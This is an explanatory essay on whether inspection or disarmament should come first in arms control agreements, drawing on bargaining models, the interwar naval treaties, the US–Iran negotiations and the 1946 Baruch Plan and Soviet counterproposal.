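# Inspection First or Disarmament First: The Order of Obligations in Arms Control

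## What the dispute over order is about

In arms control, rival states agree to limit, reduce or abolish weapons. Their agreements usually contain two kinds of obligation. Some restrict weapons by requiring a state to stop making them, stay below a ceiling, or destroy what it has. Others let the parties check whether everyone is complying, often by requiring states to admit foreign inspectors. The two kinds seldom take effect on the same day, and governments have argued since 1946 over which should come first.

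A state's position tends to depend on whether it is ahead in the weapon under negotiation. The leading power usually wants inspection working before it gives anything up, while the lagging power wants the other side's advantage gone before it opens its territory. The American and Soviet proposals of 1946 on atomic weapons took these two positions, which later became slogans. Finkelstein (1962), in *Arms inspection*, gave the Soviet slogan as "no more control than there is disarmament" and the Western one as "no more disarmament than there is control".

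Suppose one state has a hundred missiles and its rival has none, and they agree to abolish missiles and admit inspectors. If destruction comes first, the first state gives up all its missiles while its rival's territory is still closed. Ten missiles hidden there, which would have mattered little against a hundred, could now decide a war. If inspection comes first, foreign teams travel through the rival's territory and learn where its bases and factories are while the first state still has all hundred missiles. That state could then find a reason to stop before destroying any of them, and it would have gained a list of targets.

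Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call the lagging power's half of this problem the transparency–security trade-off, because access that proves compliance can also reveal secrets useful in a conflict. In their example, a visit to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may make the base easier to attack. A state that is neither behind nor cheating can also object to inspectors, because they might expose its weaknesses. By their account, Britain resisted inspection between the world wars because it feared that inspectors would see the gaps in its forces. The same worry returned in the early United Nations debates about counting troops abroad, when, as Time reported, a British spokesman admitted to holding many places "with little more than a smile and a bar of chocolate".

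Finkelstein doubted that the argument about order was sincere. Bargaining over which weapons to give up can expose a government's real strategic worries, so a government that wants to hide them may prefer to argue about inspection, which is more abstract. Finkelstein also cited the British politician Philip Noel-Baker, who held that the parties' real disagreement in 1952, and again from 1954 to 1957, was over how much to disarm. But once the talks turned to specific measures, such as a ban on nuclear tests, the parties began to argue seriously about inspection. If inspection had been only a pretext, that dispute would probably have faded as the proposals became concrete.

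### Monitoring, verification and inspection

Monitoring is gathering information on what a party is doing, as when a satellite photographs a missile field. Verification is judging, from monitoring and other evidence, whether the party is keeping the agreement, as when a government concludes from those photographs that its rival has stayed under the ceiling. In everyday use, "verification" covers both. Ifft, in *Witness for the Prosecution*, separates them because technicians and inspectors collect the data, while political leaders judge compliance. Woolf (2011) likewise explains in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for the US Congress, that analysts can sort and compare the data, but some ambiguity always remains, and politicians must decide whether it matters.

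No agreement is perfectly verifiable, so governments need some standard of "good enough". The American standard, as Woolf describes it, is confidence in detecting a militarily significant violation early enough to respond and offset the threat. This standard affects the order of steps. While the leading power still has a large arsenal, it can tolerate considerable undetected cheating, so fairly loose monitoring is enough. As the arsenal shrinks, smaller violations become significant and the monitoring has to tighten. A state that asks for "adequate inspection" is therefore asking for stricter monitoring at the end of disarmament than at the beginning.

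States do much of their monitoring from outside another state's territory, using their own satellites, radars and other sensors, such as a radar that tracks a rival's missile test. These systems are called national technical means, and governments would run them with or without a treaty. On-site inspection, a visit by foreign or international inspectors to a place inside a state, requires that state's consent, so most of the dispute over order concerns this kind of monitoring. *Coming to Terms with Security*, a United Nations lexicon (Tulliu and Schmalberger, 2003), lists more than a dozen varieties of on-site inspection. Five terms matter most here.

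| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline inspection | An early visit that checks a party's declaration of what it holds | A state declares forty launchers at a base, and inspectors go and count them |
| Routine inspection | A periodic visit that implies no suspicion | Inspectors return to the same base every year |
| Challenge inspection | A short-notice visit to a place that another party names as suspicious | A rival names an undeclared warehouse, and a team arrives within days |
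| Close-out inspection | A visit that confirms that a site no longer holds banned items | Inspectors walk through an emptied missile base |
| Managed access | Rules that let the inspected state shield unrelated secrets while inspectors answer the question of compliance | The host shrouds one machine and opens the rest of the factory |

A baseline inspection is hard on the lagging power because it comes early, often before anyone has destroyed much. A challenge inspection is hard on every country's military because no one can know in advance what the inspectors will ask to see. Managed access, which negotiators devised for the Chemical Weapons Convention, makes both easier to bear by letting the host withhold access to some places. In return, the convention requires the host to make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' doubts in some other way.

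Inspection gives other states more time to respond to breakout, in which a state openly or secretly abandons a limit to gain a military advantage before others can react. In a 1946 speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the American financier Bernard Baruch estimated that a state that seized an internationally run atomic plant on its soil might have a bomb in twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Some preparation can be lawful. Ifft points out that the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions but not preparations for them, and that evidence of preparations is not grounds for requesting an inspection.

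Neither side will take all its risks at once, so negotiators often propose a staged agreement, in which obligations take effect in a fixed order and each stage depends on the one before. For example, both states might halt production in January, admit baseline inspectors in March if the halt has held, and begin destroying weapons in June if the inspectors' counts match the declarations. Diplomats use the term "action for action" for stages in which one side takes a step in return for a step by the other, such as shutting a reactor in return for fuel.

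### Four meanings of "first"

A negotiator who says that inspection must come first may mean any of four events: the inspection rules are signed, the rules take effect, the first inspections are completed, or someone determines that those inspections are complete. These events can be years apart. Two governments with different events in mind may seem to disagree when they do not, or may discover only later that they never agreed.

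Signing an arms control treaty does not by itself allow inspections to begin. START, a treaty between the United States and Russia on strategic nuclear weapons, expired on December 5, 2009. The two countries signed its successor, New START, on April 8, 2010, but it did not enter into force until February 5, 2011, after both legislatures had approved it. For fourteen months, the two largest nuclear powers had no strategic arms treaty in force under which to inspect each other, even though they had a signed one for most of that time. A leading power that disarms on signature alone is relying on a foreign legislature to approve the treaty.

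An obligation can also be in effect long before it requires anything. In the Moscow Treaty of 2002, the United States and Russia promised to have no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each on December 31, 2012. Until that date, as Woolf notes, neither could comply with the limit or violate it. They also couldn't check each other's figures, because the treaty contained no agreed definition of what to count. A lagging power gains little by securing an early start to the other side's disarmament if the finish is ten years off, and it would do better to ask for interim deadlines.

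Staged agreements are most vulnerable at certification, because the next stage cannot begin without it. Inspection teams do not normally have the authority to certify anything. Ifft explains that under the American–Soviet treaties, a team could report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation", and the governments drew the conclusions. International bodies are in a stronger position. An agency that finds an illicit plant can confidently say that a state has broken the rules, but if it finds nothing, it cannot be sure that the state has complied, because it may have visited the wrong building or gone at the wrong time. Ifft therefore advises such bodies to be careful about certifying compliance, but he adds that anyone who takes this caution to extremes will never resolve a compliance question.

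If a staged agreement requires the leading power to destroy its weapons only after someone certifies that the lagging power hides none, the leading power can justify waiting forever. Drafters can reduce this danger by tying each stage to an observable event, such as seals on a named plant or a completed count at forty listed bases, and by agreeing beforehand who decides whether it has happened. The leading power then has to accept that some hidden weapons may have escaped the count.

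### Steps that a state can take back

How much a state risks by going first depends on whether it can undo what it has done. It can restart a halted production line or reimpose suspended sanctions, and some agreements include a snapback, a procedure that quickly restores suspended sanctions or restrictions after a violation. A state that takes a reversible step and gets nothing in return loses some time and perhaps some money.

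Other steps cannot be reversed, or can be reversed only slowly and at great expense. A state that has dismantled its weapons can build new ones if it has kept the materials and the skills, but this takes years, and its rival may not give it that long. Disclosure cannot be undone at all, because nobody can make a rival forget. Baruch accounted for this by proposing that the United States explain enough for the other delegations to understand its plan, and disclose more only after ratification. When START expired, both sides kept everything they had learned under it, and Woolf expected the data to stay useful for as long as the same weapons remained in service. That limit is some comfort to the inspected state, since a map of missile bases loses its value once the missiles have moved. Knowledge of how to build a weapon stays useful much longer.

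Many steps are only partly reversible. Suspended sanctions can legally be reimposed, but a state that sold oil during the suspension keeps the revenue. Diluted uranium can be enriched again, given working centrifuges and enough time. The useful comparison is between the time a state would need to regain its earlier position and the time its rival would need to exploit the gap.

Each side wants its own early steps to be reversible, so that it can retreat if the other fails to follow, but wants the other's early steps to be permanent. A concession that is easy to reverse is therefore safer for the side making it and worth less to the side receiving it. A production halt, for example, is an easy first step because it can be reversed, but for the same reason it offers little incentive to a rival that must disclose its secrets in exchange.

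### When the weaker state holds the programme

In the talks with North Korea and Iran, by contrast, the weaker state holds the disputed nuclear programme, so it must both accept limits and admit inspectors. The main advantage the United States can give up is its sanctions, since it is not offering to scrap its own nuclear weapons. The 2015 agreement with Iran, for example, lifted sanctions in exchange for restrictions on nuclear activities, according to Reuters' *Main provisions of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal abandoned by Trump* (2026).

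A weaker state can also make the demand that leading powers usually make. The United States left the 2015 agreement in 2018, and in February 2021 Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, set out terms for repairing it. Vahdat (2021), in *Iran*, a report for the Associated Press, quoted him as saying that Washington "must lift all sanctions in practice, then we will do verification". Iran would return to its own commitments only after that. President Joe Biden refused to move first. Khamenei's position has the same form as Baruch's in 1946, except that Khamenei wanted to verify the lifting of sanctions, while Baruch was concerned with hidden bomb plants. The words "in practice" matter because banks and oil buyers can stay away even after a government signs a waiver, and Iran would want to see the money move.

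The United States and Iran argued over the order of obligations again in June 2026, while negotiating an end to a war that had begun that year. Before the signing, a senior American official said that it would bring Iran no immediate relief and that any economic benefit would follow verified compliance, according to IANS's *Iran gets no sanctions relief until it complies* (2026). Three days later, Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, announced that Tehran would verify American compliance with some preliminary commitments before the signing, according to Xinhua's *Iran's entry into talks on nuclear issues hinges on U.S. fulfilment* (2026).

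The document that President Donald Trump signed on June 17 took effect at once. It let Iran sell oil immediately and called on Iran to dilute its highly enriched uranium, with sixty days of talks on a final deal to follow, according to ABC11's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). Sanctions relief came first, but it was reversible because the draft text waived the sanctions without permanently ending them, according to the Associated Press in *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026).

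Iran had kept the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, out of its enrichment plants since Israel attacked the country in 2025. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, argued on June 24 that the signed text put the coming nuclear work under the agency's supervision, so his inspectors would have to go in. An Iranian diplomat answered that they could come only after a final deal, as the Associated Press reported in *Dispute over nuclear inspections shows how U.S. and Iran are negotiating* (2026). The two men disagreed about when the text's inspection clause took effect. Washington's licence for the oil sales ran for sixty days, the same length as the talks, according to Ynet's *Iran denies US claim it will open nuclear sites to inspectors* (2026), so Washington could let it lapse if the inspectors had still not been admitted.

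## Why neither side wants to move first: two bargaining models

Washington limited what it could lose to Iran by making its oil licence last only sixty days. Negotiators also limit their losses when they divide a large concession into small ones. Economists have worked out fairly precisely when this should succeed, and much depends on what happens after the last step. It also matters whether the concession can be divided at all, which is doubtful for inspection.

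### Exchanging concessions a little at a time

Suppose a leading power promises to give up weapons and a lagging power promises to open its territory. Each concession lowers the payoff of the state that makes it by 10 and raises the other's by 15, so if both keep their promises, each gains 5.

If each side carries out its whole obligation in a single step, one of them has to go first. Suppose the lagging power does. The leading power then has its 15 and can save 10 by defaulting. It will perform only if its continuing relationship with the other state, including any later agreements or trade, is worth at least 10 to it. If the lagging power doubts this, it will refuse to start. The leading power has the same worry about going first.

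Now suppose the two powers split the exchange into ten equal rounds, in which the lagging power always moves first and any default ends the exchange. In the last round, the leading power can save only 1 by defaulting, so it performs if the relationship afterwards is worth at least 1. In earlier rounds it has more to lose, because a default also forfeits a gain of 0.5 from each remaining round. A relationship worth 1 is therefore enough for the leading power to perform in every round, and the lagging power never has more than 1 at risk.

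Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, gave the example of two parties who each promise a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other pays too. Whoever pays second will want to keep the money, so neither pays first. If they make a series of small payments instead, each can test the other's good faith while risking only a little money at a time. Schelling also suggested that adversaries settle some minor matters first "for 'practice'", so that each learns that the other sees the value of being trusted.

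The method fails if nothing of value continues after the last round. The leading power will then default in round ten, because it saves 1 and loses nothing. The lagging power can foresee this, so it won't make its own tenth concession. Round nine is then the last that matters, and the leading power will default there instead. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the exchange never starts. Adding rounds does not help, because even with a thousand of them the leading power would still save 0.01 by defaulting in the last one.

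A bonus that arrives only on completion can take the place of a continuing relationship. Duffy, Ochs and Vesterlund (2007) illustrated this result, which they credit to the economists Marx and Matthews, with a three-player game in *Giving Little by Little*. Each player starts with six chips. Each chip a player keeps pays that player 10 cents, and each chip in the common pot pays every player 5 cents. If the pot reaches twelve chips, everyone also gets a 10-cent bonus. In a single round no player will put in more than two chips, because a player loses 5 cents on each chip and the bonus covers only two such losses. Two chips from each player would make only six, so nobody gives anything.

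In each of four rounds, a player can contribute one chip as long as the others do too. A player who contributes in every round earns 90 cents, while one who stops early earns between 70 and 85 cents, depending on when they stop. The final chip brings in a bonus, so a player earns more by contributing it than by keeping it. In arms control, a trade agreement that took effect only after both sides had destroyed their last missile might provide the same incentive.

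When Duffy and colleagues had volunteers from two Pittsburgh universities play for money, the players gave more over four rounds than in one. They also did so when there was no bonus, and even when nobody told them what the others had given. That last result counts against Schelling's explanation too, since a player cannot test anyone's good faith without seeing the response. People evidently do not reason backward from the last round as strictly as the theory assumes. A defence ministry might reason that strictly, because it has far more at stake and employs people to look for this kind of problem.

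Small steps also work less well when nobody can take them back. Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, studied two players who can raise their level of cooperation but never lower it. In the standard version of their model, cooperation rises gradually and then levels off short of what would be best for both, however patient the players are. A player can punish the other only by refusing to go further, and that threat weakens as less remains to be done. By this reasoning, two states scrapping warheads might make deep cuts and then stall. Some irreversible steps have the opposite effect. In Chisik's (1998) model of trade agreements, firms make investments they cannot recover in order to serve the partner country. This makes a later break more costly, so the two governments can keep cutting tariffs. Scrapping a missile does not tie a state to its rival in this way,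 but converting the missile factory to make exports for that rival might.

Fearon (1998) argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that a valuable future makes an agreement easier to enforce but also gives states a reason to bargain harder and delay, since they will live with the terms for a long time. The order of moves is one of those terms. In the ten-round exchange, the second mover has never given up more than it has received, so both states would prefer to move second, although the steps are so small that this advantage hardly justifies a long dispute.

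All of this assumes that both concessions can be divided evenly. Missiles can be, but the first tour of a closed country may reveal most of what inspectors could learn. Suppose that tour accounts for 8 of the 10 that the lagging power would lose from inspection, and 12 of the 15 that the leading power would gain. The leading power then has only 3 left to gain and still owes concessions that mean a loss of 10. It will continue only if the relationship is worth at least 7 to it, compared with 1 when both concessions were made in tenths. Schelling, writing about threats, suggested that the parties might have to leave out any part of an act that could not be divided. For inspection, that would mean keeping some sites closed.

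Each state must also be able to see whether the other has done its part. It can watch a rival cut up a missile, but it may have no way to tell whether the rival is building another elsewhere. Coe and Vaynman's model deals with this problem.

### When a deal can do without inspectors

Coe and Vaynman imagine two states that bargain repeatedly over some disputed issues. State B can secretly try to arm. State A watches from outside and can offer B a better settlement in return for restraint. If A detects an attempt, the deal ends and the two return to whatever they would have done without it, which may be an arms race or a war. A deal without inspection is possible if and only if:

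δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The values below are only an illustration. They treat everything in dispute, now and in the future, as worth 100.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | What a gain of 1 in the next period is worth today | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that one attempt to arm succeeds | 0.1 |
| τ | Chance that A detects an attempt that has not succeeded | 0.3 |
| S | What the two states together save by having a deal | 10 |
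| k | What one attempt costs B | 2 |
| W | What B can expect once it has armed | 80 |
| V | What B can expect if the deal collapses before it has armed | 30 |

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. One attempt gives B a 0.1 chance of ending up with 80 instead of 30, which is worth 5 on average. The gain comes a period later, so it is worth 4.5 today. Subtracting the cost of 2 leaves a temptation of 2.5.

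The left-hand side is what B can expect to lose by cheating. A can offer at most its whole saving of 10 for restraint, because if it paid more, it would do better without a deal. B loses this reward if the attempt succeeds, because in the model everyone then learns of the new weapon. B also loses it if the attempt fails and A detects it. The combined chance is 0.1 + (0.3 × 0.9), or 0.37. Multiplying by 10 and discounting for one period gives an expected loss of 3.33. This is more than 2.5, so B complies. If A could detect only one failed attempt in ten, the expected loss would fall to 1.71 and B would cheat. The break-even value of τ is just under 0.2.

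### Too little openness and too much

If A cannot see enough from outside, B can raise τ by admitting inspectors. The minimum openness is the lowest τ that deters B from cheating. If inspectors learned only whether B was arming, B could raise τ to that minimum. Coe and Vaynman prove that some imperfect level of inspection would then support a deal, however strong B's temptation to cheat.

The transparency–security trade-off also sets a maximum level of openness, above which A would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. In the example, B can always expel the inspectors and start arming, which would get it about 33 of the 100. The deal must give B at least that much, which leaves at most 67 for A. Without inspection, a conflict is worth 60 to A. If inspection raises that value above 67, no division of the 100 will satisfy both states.

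Suppose outside monitoring gives a τ of only 0.1, and every further 0.1 gained through inspection shifts 2 points of advantage in a conflict from B to A. Any τ between roughly 0.23 and 0.46 will then support a deal. But if every 0.1 shifts 10 points, B is safe only up to a τ of about 0.17, while A needs at least 0.2 to deter cheating. No τ meets both conditions, so no deal is possible, even though both states would be better off with one.

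The gap depends partly on what the agreement bans. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing bomb fuel, which would send inspectors to a few large plants, with a ban on turning the fuel into bombs. Inspectors enforcing the second ban would have to search many military bases for small-scale work that looks like ordinary explosives testing. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend their model so that both states can arm and inspect each other, and find that a severe trade-off on either side is enough to prevent a deal.

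In the appendix, B stays closed without a deal even though A already knows that B is arming, because openness would weaken B in a conflict. Refusing inspectors is therefore poor evidence of cheating, though American officials treated it as evidence in Iraq before 2003.

Coe and Vaynman do not model the order of disarmament and inspection, but their two limits on inspection are relevant to it. A list of targets is less useful to a state with ten missiles than to one with a hundred, so the lagging power can safely allow more inspection as the leading power disarms. The minimum level of monitoring also rises as arsenals shrink. Both changes favour expanding inspection in step with reductions over completing either one first.

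### Warships, armies and aircraft between the wars

Coe and Vaynman tested their argument on the arms talks between the world wars, when the great powers limited their largest warships, called capital ships, but not their armies or air forces. Capital ships took years to build, usually in the open. The British Admiralty expected to hear of any new battleship before long, and France agreed that no country could start building one in secret. Spies might miss a ship slightly over its permitted tonnage, but not one far over it. The Washington and London naval treaties therefore did not provide for inspection, and they restrained competition in these ships until the mid-1930s.

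Armies and air forces were harder to watch from outside. Conscription let France call up skilled mechanics from civilian trades in an emergency, and factories that built commercial aircraft could switch to military ones. Inspectors could have dealt with this problem. Allied teams had supervised Germany's disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles, and both Britain and France thought the supervision had worked. France wanted inspections in any new agreement on land or air forces, but Britain refused.

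British records show why. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that certain stocks of war material had fallen "to a dangerously low level", which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. Britain had also guaranteed France's security against German attack in the Treaty of Locarno, and officials feared that inspection would show the French how little the guarantee was worth. The United States similarly worried about what Japanese inspectors might learn about its defences in the Philippines.

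This is strong evidence about Britain, whose officials recorded the fear. Coe and Vaynman also considered the rival explanation that governments tried to limit offensive weapons and keep defensive ones. They found little support for it in the conference transcripts and internal papers, and they cite the historian E. H. Carr's observation that each state said the weapons it relied on most were defensive. But three kinds of weapon in one period is a small sample, and battleships differed from aircraft in other ways, including unit cost. Coe and Vaynman also find support in the Cold War, when satellites made SALT I possible without inspectors and narrower inspections made the INF Treaty acceptable.

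### Telling military from civilian uses

Aircraft factories posed a problem because they also had legitimate uses. In a 2023 study, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe separated two aspects of this problem: how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how closely the technology is integrated with the rest of the armed forces and the economy. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) recounts their comparison of missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are large, fixed and fairly easy to recognise. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may contain trade secrets unrelated to weapons.

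In Coe and Vaynman's terms, a technology whose uses look alike raises the minimum openness, because outsiders cannot tell which use they are seeing. Close integration lowers the maximum, because inspectors see more that is unrelated to the agreement.

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Missiles in silos: satellites can count them, and a visit would reveal little else | Warships: a visit could reveal a lot, but outsiders can see enough without one |
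| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear fuel plants: inspectors must go inside, but they learn little about other forces | Satellites that could disable other satellites: inspectors would need close access and would see many other secrets |

Governments have reached agreements on every kind of technology in this table except the one in the bottom right corner. American and Soviet negotiators tried to ban anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s and again in the 1980s, and failed. One difficulty was that a spacecraft able to dock with a satellite and repair it could also sabotage it. Technology only partly explains such failures. Daley points out that talks on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention failed partly because of disputes over export controls and defensive research.

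### Superiority, domestic politics and "adequate" verification

Coe and Vaynman argue that even a state that wants to win the arms race should welcome an agreement that preserves its lead without the expense of racing. This holds only if the two states agree on how the race would end. They do in the model, because each knows the other's costs and chances of success. Real governments may each expect to come out ahead, and then no agreement can give both what they expect.

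Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argued that governments must be willing to negotiate before the question of monitoring arises. If a government seems eager for arms control, its rival may demand concessions on other issues, such as Ukraine, so both may hold back even when a safe level of inspection exists. Weisiger thought that leaders also saw little harm in having no agreement, since nothing like the Cuban Missile Crisis had frightened them.

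Domestic opponents can also obstruct a deal. Coe and Vaynman reply that these opponents have an argument only because the trade-off is severe, since the other side would accept enough intrusive inspections to satisfy any hawk if inspections were harmless. This assumes that hawks have a fixed standard, but Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, found that people who did not want significant arms control used the real difficulties of verification to block it.

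The test ban talks gave such people plenty of material. A state can muffle an underground nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Nobody knew how well this would work, and neither opponents nor supporters of a ban could derive their standard from the science alone. Daley writes that opponents assumed muffling would work very well, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to carry out and what would follow if the cheater were exposed.

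The American standard originally covered only militarily significant violations, but it has changed too. During the START negotiations, Secretary of State James Baker added that the United States should be able to detect patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk, according to New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*. Such a change raises the minimum openness required even if the other side's weapons and intentions stay the same.

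Daley describes a problem that can reinforce itself. Fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. The rival's domestic opponents of the agreement cite this uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof, which requires more intrusive inspection and so renews the fear of spying. Daley was writing about AI agreements, but the same could happen with missiles. If opponents can keep raising the standard, they can push the minimum inspection their side requires above any maximum the other side could accept.

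Better inspection would not have satisfied every government. Gallagher's history of the test ban talks ends with the Reagan administration announcing that a comprehensive ban was not an American priority, even if the United States could verify it satisfactorily.

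## Atomic weapons, 1946 to 1949: the Baruch Plan and the Soviet counterproposal

In January 1946 the United Nations General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways of limiting atomic energy to peaceful uses and removing atomic weapons from national arsenals. Its members were the eleven states on the Security Council, plus Canada whenever it had no Council seat. Only the United States had atomic bombs. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb. The Assembly told the Commission to proceed by separate stages, each building confidence for the next, but let the Commission decide what the stages should be.

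### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

The American government expected the other delegations to look to it for a plan. Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, headed a committee that asked five consultants to draft one. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power agency, chaired the group, which included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report. It proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own and run every plant in the world able to make bomb fuel.

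The last chapter of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, on the transition to international control, required only one major step to come first. The Authority had to survey the world's uranium and bring it under control. In the report's view, the Americans could then hand over their ore, fuel plants, stocks of bomb fuel, finished bombs and weapons laboratory in many different orders, and the final system would work equally well. The report left the order to the negotiators because it "may be decisive for the acceptability of the international controls".

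The Acheson-Lilienthal Report also reassured American readers that if the scheme collapsed halfway, the existing plants would still be on American soil and the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". A Soviet reader could take little comfort from this, because by then foreign geologists would have toured the Soviet Union's uranium deposits while the United States would still be the only country with bombs.

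Acheson's committee made two further points about timing in a covering letter. It estimated that the information the other delegations needed at the outset might shorten a well-equipped rival's five-year bomb programme by up to a year. It also noted that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when the Authority opened. Production would have to end at some stage, but the committee left the date to the American government. Soviet delegates were still quoting the letter at the United Nations in 1949, and one of their opponents complained that they took it out of context.

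### Baruch's order and Gromyko's order

Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the Commission on June 14, 1946. In the text that Atomic Archive reproduces, he set three conditions for American disarmament. Governments had to agree on an adequate system of control, put it into effective operation, and fix punishments for violators. The United States would then stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones as the treaty required, and see that the Authority had full information on how to produce atomic energy. Baruch wanted the Authority's charter to set the stages of this transition, or at least how to move from one to the next. At each stage, the United States would hand over as much control of its atomic industry as that stage required.

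American disarmament would therefore have to wait until someone had judged that control was working. By the end of 1946 the Commission's majority had decided that the Commission itself would determine when each stage was complete. The American delegate John Hickerson later pointed out that the Commission made decisions by majority vote, according to the summary records in the United Nations' *International Control of Atomic Energy* (1949). He meant this as proof that Washington could not prolong the transition on its own, but majority voting gave little protection to the Soviet delegation, which could usually count on only one other vote, at first Poland's.

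Baruch had also added to the consultants' plan a demand that no Security Council veto protect anyone who broke the atomic agreement. Each of the Council's five permanent members could veto action against a state. Goldschmidt, the French delegation's scientific adviser, writes in his retrospective account, *A forerunner of the NPT?*, that the veto had been a major condition of Soviet membership in the United Nations.

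Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered the Baruch Plan on June 19 with a draft convention that reversed its order, putting disarmament before inspection. States would promise never to use, produce or store atomic weapons. Within three months of the convention's entry into force they would destroy all their stocks, finished or unfinished, and within six months they would pass laws with severe penalties for violators. As the N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* reported, Gromyko also proposed two committees, one to study the exchange of scientific information and the other to study how to prevent harmful uses. He insisted on keeping the veto.

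Gromyko's convention contained no international inspection and left each government to catch and punish its own violators. Goldschmidt regarded this as unilateral American disarmament with nothing in return. President Truman refused to "throw away our gun" until the rest of the world could not arm against the United States, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*.

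### What each side would have held at each step

The United States had only nine atomic bombs at the end of June 1946 and thirteen a year later, although Goldschmidt put the 1946 figure at about six. Early in 1947 it probably had none fully assembled, so it could not have used them at short notice.

The table compares the two orders. Baruch left the detailed schedule to the treaty, so the middle stages shown for his plan follow the sequence in the Acheson–Lilienthal report, as Goldschmidt describes it.

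| Stage | What the United States would hold | What the Soviet Union would hold |
|---|---|---|
| **Baruch:** treaty ratified | All its bombs, with production still allowed | Closed territory, but no veto over punishment |
| **Baruch:** Authority controls uranium | All its bombs | No secret ore supply, and foreign staff on its soil |
| **Baruch:** Authority controls plants and bomb fuel | Its finished bombs and weapons laboratories | No independent way to make a bomb |
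| **Baruch:** transition complete | No bombs, but experienced bomb-makers | No bombs and no experience of making them |
| **Gromyko:** convention in force | Its bombs, but no right to make more | Closed territory and any secret programme |
| **Gromyko:** three months later | No bombs, but its plants and experience | Closed territory and any secret programme |
| **Gromyko:** control measures, if agreed | No bombs, but its plants and experience | A veto over enforcement |

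Under Baruch's sequence, the Soviet Union would have taken its largest risk at the second stage and could not have undone it. As Goldschmidt explains, it relied on the secrecy of its military and industrial sites for protection against an American atomic attack. Foreign staff would have begun to uncover these sites while the United States still had atomic bombs to use against them. If the process had stopped at the third stage, the American monopoly would have been safer than before, because the Authority would already have controlled the uranium that a rival needed.

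Gromyko's proposal to disarm before inspections began put the early risk on the United States, though that risk was smaller than it appears. The draft convention did not require the Americans to dismantle their plants, so they could have resumed production sooner than anyone else could have started. Their difficulty would have been knowing when to resume. If the convention had taken effect at the start of 1947, the United States would have destroyed its last bomb by April. If the Soviet government had then cheated and kept to its actual timetable, it would have tested a bomb in August 1949, and without inspectors Washington might have had no warning.

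Gromyko's draft also gave Moscow no means of checking that the Americans had destroyed their bombs. Goldschmidt thought the stock was too small for Washington to have hidden a significant number, but even two bombs would have mattered a great deal in a world that was supposed to have none. Moscow would probably have asked to see the bombs destroyed if it had expected its proposal to become a treaty.

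American officials noticed at once that the Soviet proposal did not provide for inspectors. In a telegram from Moscow, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, Smith (1946) called the proposal "thoroughly disingenuous" and inspection the basic issue. He suggested offering to discuss limits on all weapons if inspectors could move freely through military sites and factories. He reasoned that Soviet acceptance would be a triumph and that refusal would expose the Soviet position.

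In *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence* (1946), Secretary of Commerce Henry Wallace asked Truman how Americans would feel if only Russia had the bomb, and it also had long-range bombers and air bases within a thousand miles of their coasts. Wallace wanted a treaty with "a definite sequence of events" for establishing international control. Truman later asked him to resign. Three years after that, the United States still had not proposed a sequence.

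### How the Soviet position moved

The Soviet delegation's advisers saw that opposing inspection made it look bad. On October 12, 1946, the physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn wrote to Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov and to Lavrentii Beria, who oversaw the bomb programme. Skobeltsyn complained of "passive defense" in the Commission and warned that the Soviet Union seemed to reject the whole idea of verification. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway, describes this letter and the cables that followed.

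On October 28 Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. The next day Molotov presented a four-point disarmament proposal to the General Assembly that still contained nothing on inspection. On November 7 Molotov cabled Stalin that the Americans were criticizing this omission. He suggested a fifth point calling for permanent international control within the Security Council system and for special inspection bodies. Stalin approved it two days later, commenting only that the inspection of general arms reductions should be separate from atomic inspection, because the first would be temporary and the second permanent.

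The Commission voted on December 30, at Baruch's insistence. Columbia Journalism School's *1946* recounts that Gromyko asked again that morning for an early convention banning the bomb, but that the majority wanted the ban in a single treaty covering all aspects of control. Ten members approved the principles of the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Baruch then resigned. The vote did not settle the matter, because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council.

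On June 11, 1947, Gromyko finally explained what inspection would involve under the Soviet plan. An International Control Commission with its own international staff would periodically visit mines and atomic plants. Inspectors could weigh and analyse materials, check accounts against stocks, and study production methods as far as control required. They could carry out special investigations when they had grounds to suspect a violation. States would keep their mines and plants, and the commission could only recommend action to governments and the Security Council.

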